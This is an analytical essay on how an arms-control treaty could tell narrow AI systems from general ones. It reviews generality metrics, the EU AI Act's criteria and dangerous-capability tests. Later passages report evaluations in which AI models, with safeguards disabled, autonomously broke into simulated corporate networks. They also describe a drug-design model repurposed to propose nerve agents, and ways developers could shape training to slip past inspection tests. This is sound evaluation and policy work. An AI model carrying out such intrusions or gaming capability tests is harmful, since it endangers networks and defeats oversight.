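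The formula measures how efficiently a system learns rather than the skills it ends up with, which is a serious drawback for a treaty. It could give a low score to a system with expert skill in fifty domains if the developer had needed enormous amounts of data to train it, but a rival would fear that system just as much as one that had learned from less. The formula may be more useful for judging whether a narrow system will stay narrow, since an efficient learner could pick up new domains soon after an inspection.

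The inputs are also hard to get. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are all defined using a version of Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly, so inspectors could only estimate them. To do that, they would need to know what was built into the system and what data it trained on, which developers guard closely. Chollet's practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids some of these problems by using puzzles that assume only the basic knowledge he thinks humans are born with, such as ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry. But ARC tests one kind of reasoning, so it can't show whether a system can design proteins or plan a military campaign.

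Chollet's formula requires people to set the scope and decide how much each task is worth. He argues that "general" means little without a stated scope. He favours tasks that matter to humans, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. His formula makes the choices involved more explicit than theirs does, but two governments would still have to agree on them.

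### Separating breadth from level by difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives the most useful formula for a treaty, because it produces separate numbers for an agent's capability and its generality. Under its definition, a fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it, while a specialist solves some very hard tasks but fails some easy ones.

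They illustrate this with two agents that have the same average score on six tasks of four questions each. The first scores fairly evenly on all six, while the second fails two completely, so the first looks more general. But sorting the same questions into four different domains shows that the first agent failed every question in one domain. Sorting them by difficulty shows that the second agent does well on the easy questions and poorly on the hard ones, while the first has mixed results at every level.

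Their method plots the share of tasks an agent solves, ψ, against difficulty, h. Capability is the area under this curve. A second quantity, M, is the area under the curve of h × ψ, which grows when more of the agent's successes come from hard tasks. The formulas for spread and generality are:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Take three imaginary agents, tested on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. They all have the same capability:

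| Tasks the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| No tasks up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. On this normalised scale the three agents get 1, 0 and −1.

The method identified some real specialists. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two of the programs relied on arithmetic progressions and achieved high capability, but they were less general than most of the people. They could solve hard series based on these progressions but failed easy series that followed other patterns. A declared drug-design system should show similarly uneven results on a broad set of tests.

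The metric is also fairly robust to the trick of splitting a domain. Suppose the five domains in the earlier example have equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty, and the protein model solves all the protein tasks and nothing else. It solves 20% of tasks at each level, which gives it a capability of 2 and a normalised generality of 0. If the inspectors include five times as many protein tasks, it solves five-ninths of tasks at each level. Its capability rises to 5.6, but its normalised generality stays at 0 because its success rate still does not depend on difficulty.

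This only works if the tests include other domains and everyone agrees how hard the tasks are. A chess program tested only on chess problems could look perfectly general, because it would solve the easy ones and fail the hardest. Agreeing on difficulty also means deciding whether a particular question about contract law is as hard as a particular question about enzymes. Some tasks have a natural scale, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember. Otherwise, researchers can rate a task by how many other agents fail it, but then the rating depends on which agents they include.

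A generality score can change with the way difficulty is rated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by their petals and sepals. They rated each flower's difficulty first by how many of the flowers with the most similar measurements belonged to other species, and then by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify it. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under the first rating and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, under the second. More capable programs tended to be less general under the first rating and slightly more general under the second. Since two reasonable ratings gave different results even for flowers, negotiators should expect larger differences for tasks in law and military planning.

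General systems with strange gaps pose another problem. An assistant that writes good software but sometimes fails at simple arithmetic would get a lower generality score for failing easy tasks, and a much weaker system without such gaps could score higher. As with the simple breadth score, a treaty would have to use both numbers, or it might let the more dangerous system through.

### Ability profiles and human batteries

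Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build the missing scale of difficulty in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it involves. Each rubric runs from 0, meaning the task makes no such demand, to 5 or more.

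GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 tasks from existing benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of a group of five people. The researchers then tested 15 language models and plotted how often each succeeded as the tasks became more demanding. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Each model therefore gets 18 ability scores rather than a single measure of generality.

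The main advantage is that the scale stays the same when the tasks change. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and compares it to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is much more useful than knowing she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar. Such a profile could help inspectors replace old test questions with new ones of equal difficulty. It also does not depend on which other systems they have tested.

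The scales showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also relied heavily on several other abilities. Few of the benchmarks required much spatial reasoning or social understanding. A treaty that simply averaged scores from fifty popular benchmarks would have the same gaps.

The scales also have limits as a treaty marker. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems, all of them language models, which can at least attempt any written question. AlphaFold can't read questions, so it can't take most of these tests, and inspectors would have to decide whether to score it zero. Zero seems fair for AlphaFold, but another system might be able to do the work and lack only a way to read the question.

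The scales also describe mental abilities, whereas a treaty would probably list domains of use. A protein-design model's skill would appear partly as scientific knowledge and partly as reasoning, if it appeared at all. Combining the profile's 18 abilities into a single measure of generality would again raise the questions of weighting and level.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, combines abilities into one number. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities fit together. The battery has ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and hearing. Each contributes up to 10% of the total, so a system that matched the adult in every area would score 100%. GPT-4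 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The formula caps each area at 10%, which is useful for a treaty because a specialist system can't get a high total by being superhuman at one thing. A total close to 100% would show breadth, but totals in the middle are ambiguous, since 50% could mean full marks in five areas or half marks in all ten.

Low marks in one area may also mislead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes the profile that the battery found as "jagged", with strong knowledge and a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. A system with that weakness could still be general enough to worry a rival, and its owner might be able to compensate with an external database.

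Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) also separates performance from breadth, but it classifies systems rather than measuring them. It sorts them into levels such as "Emerging" and "Competent", with separate columns for narrow and general systems, and has no formula for calculating where a system belongs. It placed the leading language models of its time at "Emerging AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality grades are also a classification.

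These approaches can classify the same system differently. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current AI systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that it held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under those based on DeepMind's levels, the human battery or Chollet's learning efficiency. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the details are open to dispute, but, as with MuZero, more testing would not have settled the disagreement. He argues that whoever sets the definition gains power over when regulations or contracts take effect, which in a treaty would mean power over whose systems become illegal.

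### What a common factor shows

Another approach is to define generality from the data. Systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which suggests that a single underlying quality explains most of the scores. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's mental test results and called the underlying quality *g*, for general intelligence.

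The standard method for finding such a quality is factor analysis. A researcher makes a table with a row for each system and a column for each test, and calculates how strongly every pair of columns is correlated. The method then looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations. With a single factor, the model is:

score on a test ≈ (test's loading × system's factor score) + remainder

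The loading is how strongly the test reflects the common factor. The remainder is whatever the factor doesn't explain, such as skill specific to that test or luck. If one factor explains most of the differences between systems, a single number can predict their scores fairly well.

AI systems' scores on different tests correlate for several reasons that have little to do with any one system being general. Newer models tend to use more computation and better data, so they improve at law and software together, even if neither skill helps the other. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old usually has bigger feet and a larger vocabulary than a five-year-old, though one doesn't cause the other. Developers also use similar methods and data, and many benchmarks require the same abilities, such as careful reading.

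A strong common factor is therefore a property of a group of systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that a group can have a high *g* and still contain a few extreme specialists. Conversely, when they gave maze puzzles to 496 people, they found no factor that explained more than about 12% of the variation, yet some individuals solved the puzzles in a very general way by their measure. They also point out that adding many copies of one specialised agent, which is easy with software, could change the analysis so much that the other agents look like outliers.

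Factor analysis would be awkward for a treaty because a system's status could change when somebody else released new models. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors researchers found in language models shifted between two studies only a few months apart. The method also needs many systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a rough minimum of ten systems per test, so a list of fifty tests would need about 500. Few of the world's leading models are independent enough of one another for such a sample.

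The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related idea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates a capability, C, for each system and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark, along with a slope, a, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

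When a system's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The method finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results. This allows comparisons between systems that took different tests, which is useful when new benchmarks replace ones that have become too easy.

But the index measures a system's overall level of capability, not its breadth. Suppose a software benchmark and a law benchmark have the same difficulty and slope. A system that scores 50% on both has the same best-fitting value of C as one that scores 90% on software and 10% on law, and that value predicts 50% on each test for both systems. Only the gap between the second system's predicted and actual scores shows that it is a specialist, and the index leaves that gap out.

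Narrow systems would also tend to be missing from an index of this kind, because they can't take most of the tests. If a protein model took only protein tests, the formula would not treat its missing results as zeros, so the model could get a high capability value from the one thing it does well. Among chatbots, a higher index value usually means better results in many domains, so the index could help a state decide which of a rival's general systems deserve most attention, but it could not show that a system declared narrow is narrow.

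### Agreeing the tasks in advance

The best reply to these objections is that a treaty does not need the true measure of generality. The parties could agree on a list of domains, the tasks in each, the weights and the formula before anyone runs a test. Once both sides had signed, neither could split the protein domain to suit itself. The list would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was the 600 km limit on cruise missiles, and the 1997 parties agreed on target speeds without a shared theory of what made a defence strategic.

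A fixed list has practical advantages too. Chollet criticizes skill tests but accepts that benchmarks are reproducible, cheap to run many times and the same for everyone. Negotiators could also try their list on existing systems before signing and drop any test that gave absurd results. This strong case deals with most of the problem of task choice. For a treaty, a rule that both sides accept and can repeat may be more useful than a better theory that only one side trusts.

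The drawback of a list of tests is that developers can train systems specifically to pass it. Chollet warns that people who optimise for one metric often take shortcuts on everything it leaves out. He gives the example of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning entries are often too specialised for the real problem behind the contest. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about randomness. If a fixed set of tests defined it, somebody could construct a sequence that passed every test despite having an obvious pattern.

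Developers usually train systems to raise their test scores, but under a treaty that permits narrow systems, they would want low scores outside the declared domain. If the tests covered software, law, persuasion and mathematics, a developer could leave these subjects out of the training data and keep logistics, intelligence analysis and chemistry. The system would fail the tests without deliberately underperforming, and could still be broad in ways that matter to a rival.

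Scores can also be too high. Prunty and colleagues warn that tests designed for people are probably in the training data of language models, which may then recognise the answers without having the ability being tested. A narrow system that had memorised a published test could therefore look more general than it is. A dishonest owner could also blame a suspiciously high score on leaked questions. Inspectors would need new questions to check whether the score reflected memorisation or ability.

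The parties could therefore publish the domains and the rules for writing tasks, but keep the questions secret until the test. For some subjects, a program could generate new questions of known difficulty, much as researchers produced the letter series. Secret questions make memorising useless, but they don't stop a developer from building a system around the published domains. To make that harder, the parties could agree on a very long list and draw a few domains at random for each inspection.

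Suppose the list has 200 domains and the inspectors draw 20. They would almost certainly catch a system that is strong in half of the domains, but about a third of the time they would miss one that is strong in only ten undeclared domains. A longer test would catch more systems, but it would cost more and reveal more of each system's abilities to a rival. The two states would also need someone they both trust to write the secret questions and keep each year's set as hard as the last.

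## How real systems would be classified

An inspector can only test a system through its interface, meaning the inputs it accepts and the outputs it returns. The interface may be much narrower than the model behind it, so a low score outside the declared domain may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the product offers no way to use it. To tell which, inspectors would have to find out what the same weights could do with a different interface.

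### Systems that are narrow by design

Stockfish, a free chess program, is the easiest case to classify. It takes a chess position, returns a move and plays far better than any human. It can't take the other tests on a treaty's list, and a better interface wouldn't help, because its weights hold only what it learned about chess. If a developer connected it to a chatbot, the combined system could discuss law and play superb chess, but all of its legal knowledge would come from the chatbot.

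The classification of a game-playing program depends on whether the system is taken to be the learning method or the trained network. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the Go network can't play chess. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game with MuZero, which Aguirre lists as strongly general. A profile describes one trained network, so it would show each of these networks as narrow. A state worried about the learning method would need a rule about research instead.

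Weather models are nearly as clear. DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the next ten days of weather from the recent state of the atmosphere. Microsoft's Aurora has more uses. Its developers trained it on a large mixture of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones. Its profile might contain four or five high scores, all on tasks involving the air and sea.

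AlphaFold would do well on several tests of molecular structure, since its third version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It could not do the other tests on the list, and as with Stockfish, this limit comes from the model itself. An AI agent that plans experiments might run AlphaFold thousands of times, but the wider range of abilities would come from the agent, and inspectors should test the two together.

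Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, is harder to classify. Its developers trained it much like a language model, by making it predict the next letter in DNA sequences. It can write new stretches of DNA and estimate whether a mutation is harmful. Nobody trained it specifically to assess mutations, and Aguirre treats good performance outside the deliberate training as a sign of strong generality.

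The way developers trained Evo 2 also makes it look general. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of AI mainly by training method. Developers train a task-specific system on examples of its task labeled with the right answers. A general-purpose model learns by self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of its training data, without targeting any other task. Evo 2 fits the second description, though Wang, Selbst and colleagues note in a footnote that developers build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks.

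A capability profile would be better evidence for classifying Evo 2 than its training method. The profile would show skill across much of biology and none in software, law or persuasion, whatever interface the inspectors used. Evo 2 is therefore narrow by design, though it would look broader on a list that split biology into many domains.

### Narrow products built on general models

In 2024 Waymo described EMMA, a research model for driving built on Google's Gemini, a general model that handles both text and images. EMMA takes camera images and written directions, and writes out the car's planned path as text. An inspector who tested it in a car would learn only about its driving. Waymo used Gemini partly for its general knowledge of the world, so EMMA probably retains some of that knowledge, though training on driving can overwrite other abilities. A model trained only on driving might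 drive identically, and inspectors could tell the two apart only by putting general questions to each model directly.

Theorem provers are a mixed case. DeepSeek built the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on its general language model DeepSeek-V3, and trained it further to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A company could offer such a prover through a website that returns only proofs Lean has accepted, and the profile would then show only mathematics. Someone with the weights could ask the model about chemistry or law. Its answers might be good, or the training on proofs might have made them worse. Even the restricted website would have uses outside mathematics, because engineers can state properties of software and cryptographic systems as theorems.

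Suppose an army fine-tunes a general language model to plan supply convoys. Officers enter stocks, vehicles and road conditions in a form, and the system returns a timetable. Through the form, it appears as narrow as Stockfish. If the original training took 10^25 arithmetic operations and the fine-tuning took 10^21, the army has added 0.01% to the training and probably removed very little of the model's general ability. Direct tests of the model would show nearly the same capability profile as the original's. The system is narrow almost entirely because of the form, which a programmer could replace in an afternoon.

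Wang and colleagues would classify all three as general, since they consider a general-purpose model to be general even after fine-tuning for a single prediction task. That seems right for the convoy planner. It is less certain for a model trained so heavily on one task that it fails at everything else. For such a model, a direct test would be more informative than its history.

### The European Union's definition

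The European Union's AI Act is the main attempt to draw this line in law. It places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or what score counts as competent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an indicative criterion with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if:

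- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (the small pieces of data a model learns from). By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The figure roughly matches a passage in the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general.

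The Commission used these proxies because it did not think it feasible to list the abilities that make a model general. It also wanted conditions that were easy to check, since many companies must work out whether the law applies to them. A developer can easily estimate its own training compute. The Commission chose language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it judged that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It describes compute as an imperfect proxy, and the guidelines are not binding.

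The Commission also raised the compute threshold tenfold during drafting, after deciding that some of its smaller reference models came from academic groups and non-profits and did not represent what the Act was meant to cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, puts the draft threshold at 10^22. Around the time of publication, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at the final threshold of 10^23 and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

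Most of the guidelines' examples are of large models that are not general, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Models that play chess or video games and models of the weather or physical systems fail the criterion because they produce none of the listed outputs. A speech transcription model meets it because it produces text, but the guidelines still class it as narrow if transcription is all it does competently. They treat models that read text aloud, generate music or increase image resolution the same way. One example is a sound-effects model that can produce speech but can't stay consistent through a brief conversation.

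The criterion is therefore only a presumption. A model can meet it without being general, and a smaller model still counts if it is in fact general. Judging the transcription model by either its compute or its output type gives the wrong classification. The correct one depends on whether the model can do anything else well, and the guidelines include no test for that.

Applied to the systems discussed above, the criterion gives these results:

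| System | What a broad profile would show | What limits the system | EU indicative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Chess only | The model | Not met |
| GraphCast | Weather only | The model | Not met |
| AlphaFold | Molecular structure only | The model | Not met |
| Evo 2 | Much of biology | The model | Not met, despite its large training compute |
| EMMA | Driving in the car, probably more if tested directly | Mostly the interface | Depends on the compute behind its Gemini base |
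| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Mathematics on a restricted website, possibly more if tested directly | The interface and the later training | Met |
| Convoy planner | Logistics through the form, nearly everything if tested directly | The interface | Met, but the Act exempts purely military systems |

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the same estimate, that took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times the threshold, but Evo 2 does not meet the output rule because DNA is not on the list of outputs.

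European law considers the model inside a product as well as the product itself, and a treaty could usefully do the same. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a general-purpose model counts as being on the market even when a company has built it into another system. An earlier Commission Q&A says that a model fine-tuned to excel at one task can still be general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission wrote this rule to assign those duties, but it would also be a reasonable starting point for deciding when a fine-tuned model needs to be reclassified, though a small amount of training can sometimes add a dangerous skill.

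### Replacing the proxies with tests

In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission left open the possibility of using benchmarks later. Its Joint Research Centre, which gives it scientific advice, had already asked outside experts how this might work. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose the following procedure:

1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use.
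2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether in writing, in speech or through examples.
3. Test the remaining models in four areas: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
4. Combine the results, either by averaging them or by counting how many areas reach a pass mark.

For the third step they recommend the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, which Pacchiardi also helped to develop.

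They tried this on 15 language models and found that the type of average made little difference to the results, but the pass mark mattered a lot. On their average scores, eight models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, OpenAI's o1, at 4.5. They leave the choice of pass mark to policymakers but suggest that 4.0 captures what people intuitively think of as general. They give GPT-4o as an example, although it scores 3.90 in their results and would fail at that mark.

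The pass mark of 4.0 gives odder results for other systems. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scores 3.73 and fails, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scores 4.13 and passes. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scores 2.30. It could write code, poems and business letters, though often not very well, and most people would call it general. It fails because a pass mark based on ability depends on how well a system does tasks as well as how many kinds it can do. This may suit a regulator who wants to identify competent models, but under a treaty that permits narrow systems, it would classify a weak general model as narrow, alongside AlphaFold.

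Most of the separation between narrow and general systems happens at the second step. Stockfish, GraphCast and AlphaFold would all drop out there, before any testing. The convoy planner would too if inspectors had access only to its form, which accepts no open-ended instructions. Burden and colleagues recognise that the interface affects the result. They describe a language model with no user interface as an "inert matrix", and advise policymakers to specify which surrounding components a model may use. In a treaty, the first step would have to require access to the model itself, because otherwise the owner could decide the outcome through the design of the form.

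*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) summarises a companion study in the same series that uses a weighted set of benchmarks to identify the most advanced models. The study recommends updating the approach every six months, which few treaties could do. Chollet's warning about optimising for a metric also applies here. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AI Act assumes every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately.

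The Commission has not adopted either proposal. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but in July of that year Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 FLOP.

### General models that look narrow

If inspectors certify the convoy planner as narrow, the army keeps a general model under a permit meant for narrow systems. The obvious remedy is to classify the weights rather than the product. Inspectors would ask which model the developer started from, then test the fine-tuned version directly, without the form.

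A strict rule of this kind would ban many harmless cars, translators and medical assistants, because developers often build specialised products on general models. They do this because it is cheaper than starting again and because a task such as driving benefits from broad knowledge. The rule would push them back towards models trained for one job. Some supporters of a ban on general systems would welcome that, but a government with a large AI industry probably would not.

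A treaty might instead permit a general model that its owner had locked into one use. Burden and colleagues mention that some form of cryptographic verification might ensure that a model runs only in a specific application, such as inside a particular robot. Manufacturers already lock devices against their customers, but a treaty lock would have to hold against the state that built the system, which may have unlocked copies of the same weights elsewhere. A rival worried that general systems will run armies or laboratories has some reason to accept a reliable lock on each deployed copy, but the lock doesn't help a rival worried that the other side has such a system at all.

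### Narrow systems that matter

The opposite error is to conclude that a system is safe because it is correctly classified as narrow. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their drug-design software to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and designing a molecule is only part of making a weapon. But the software would have met any treaty's definition of narrow, because a broad capability profile would have shown strength in only one area.

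Other narrow systems could upset a military balance without being weapons. Nuclear powers rely on submarines being hard to find, because the missiles on board would survive a first strike and so deter one. A model that could only pick out the sound of a submarine from ocean noise, but did so much more reliably than existing methods, might alarm a rival more than a chatbot with expert knowledge of fifty subjects.

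The AI Act has a gap of this kind. Its strictest duties for models apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If a genome model is not general-purpose, it would fall outside the class regardless of its training compute or its skill at designing viruses, though other parts of the Act might apply to how people use it.

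This is the main argument for combining a limit on generality with domain caps, which restrict skill in a listed field however narrow the system is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a related idea for reporting rules. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order measured compute rather than skill, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

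Wang and colleagues would object to both kinds of limit on the model. They argue that compute and size are poor proxies for harm, and that governments should mostly regulate uses and their effects. This argument is strong within one country, where a regulator can inspect a hospital or sue an employer. But a state can't see how a rival's navy uses its models, so it has more reason to care what those models can do.

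Domain caps can cover only the fields that negotiators already fear. In chemistry and biology, a cap may also block useful work, because a model must be able to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. Some caps would be almost impossible to negotiate. To agree on a cap for submarine detection, each navy would have to discuss how well its own system works, and the test recordings would show the other side what its submarines sound like.

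## Tests for dangerous capabilities

A cap on one dangerous skill requires a dangerous-capability test. The tests that require the least work measure knowledge related to a harmful task. The most realistic ones simulate the whole task and can take months to prepare.

### From question sets to simulated attacks

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks how to troubleshoot virus experiments. A high score shows that a system has relevant knowledge, though not that a user could put it into practice. A low score is most useful when compared with another model's score. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that if a new model scores consistently below one already judged safe, its developer can infer that the new model is acceptable too. Rival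 states could use this comparison only if they first agreed on a reference model.

A simulated task requires the system to act, for example by breaking into a prepared target and retrieving a hidden piece of text in a capture-the-flag challenge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses 70 narrow cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise, and gives each model five attempts at each. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Results like this show that a system has separate skills, but not that it can combine them into an attack.

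Testers often use simulated tasks to check for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think an attacker needs. If the system lacks that skill, its other abilities matter less. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. It also notes that an attacker could combine a model good at generating ideas with one good at carrying them out, even if each would fail alone. Treaty inspectors who tested one declared system at a time would miss such a pair.

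Human trials measure how much an AI system helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without AI, then compare the two groups' success rates. They call the difference "uplift". These trials are slow and expensive, but a model's score alone cannot show what a person would achieve using the model.

The most realistic cyber tests use a cyber range, a full simulated network that the system has to attack by itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes AISI's first large corporate range, "The Last Ones", in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A system that finishes has shown that it can carry out a long attack alone, at least on a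 network of that kind.

### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the volunteers the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

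The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein as a stand-in for a pathogen. Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further on nearly every intermediate step.

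Leading models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, which would have suggested a much larger effect. In another human trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to recognize unhealthy cells. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

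The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks later, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range matters most for a treaty because it indicates how much help the trial could have missed.

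The result is also old, since the volunteers used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of December 2026. The volunteers had only four hours of training in how to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

### The Zero Energy network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

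*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The company's office, management and research systems are separate from one another, and its machines run protective software. Each AI model started on a computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password in the scrambled form that Windows stores.

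Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested three OpenAI models on a cyber range. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took just over five hours. Both Astra models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

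The models also had an advantage AISI had not intended. An error in the router's settings let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result therefore does not show that they could have got past the outer layer. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than any claim about how secure a network they can defeat.

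Zorz lists other limits that AISI acknowledged. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because the set didn't work well on the simulated machines. It had also disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. Without those safeguards, the test is a poor guide to what the public can do with these models, but it suits a treaty, because a state that owns a model can remove the safeguards itself.

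### Why one success outweighs thirty failures

One success proves that a system has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test. Repeated failures make a high success rate unlikely, but they cannot show that the rate is zero.

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

If a system succeeds 5% of the time, inspectors who test it 30 times have about a 21% chance (0.95^30) of seeing no successes. An owner who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance of 100 straight failures is only about 0.6%.

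By the same formula, inspectors who see n failures and no successes can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Thirty failures put the upper limit at about 10%, and 300 put it at about 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. That is cheap for a government, but running the attempts one after another would take more than six months. A human trial on the same scale would be far harder to arrange.

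Results from only a few attempts can easily mislead. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, five attempts would have had a 17% chance of all failing, which could have led a tester to conclude that the model was unable to complete the range. Small samples also leave doubt about reliability, since 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

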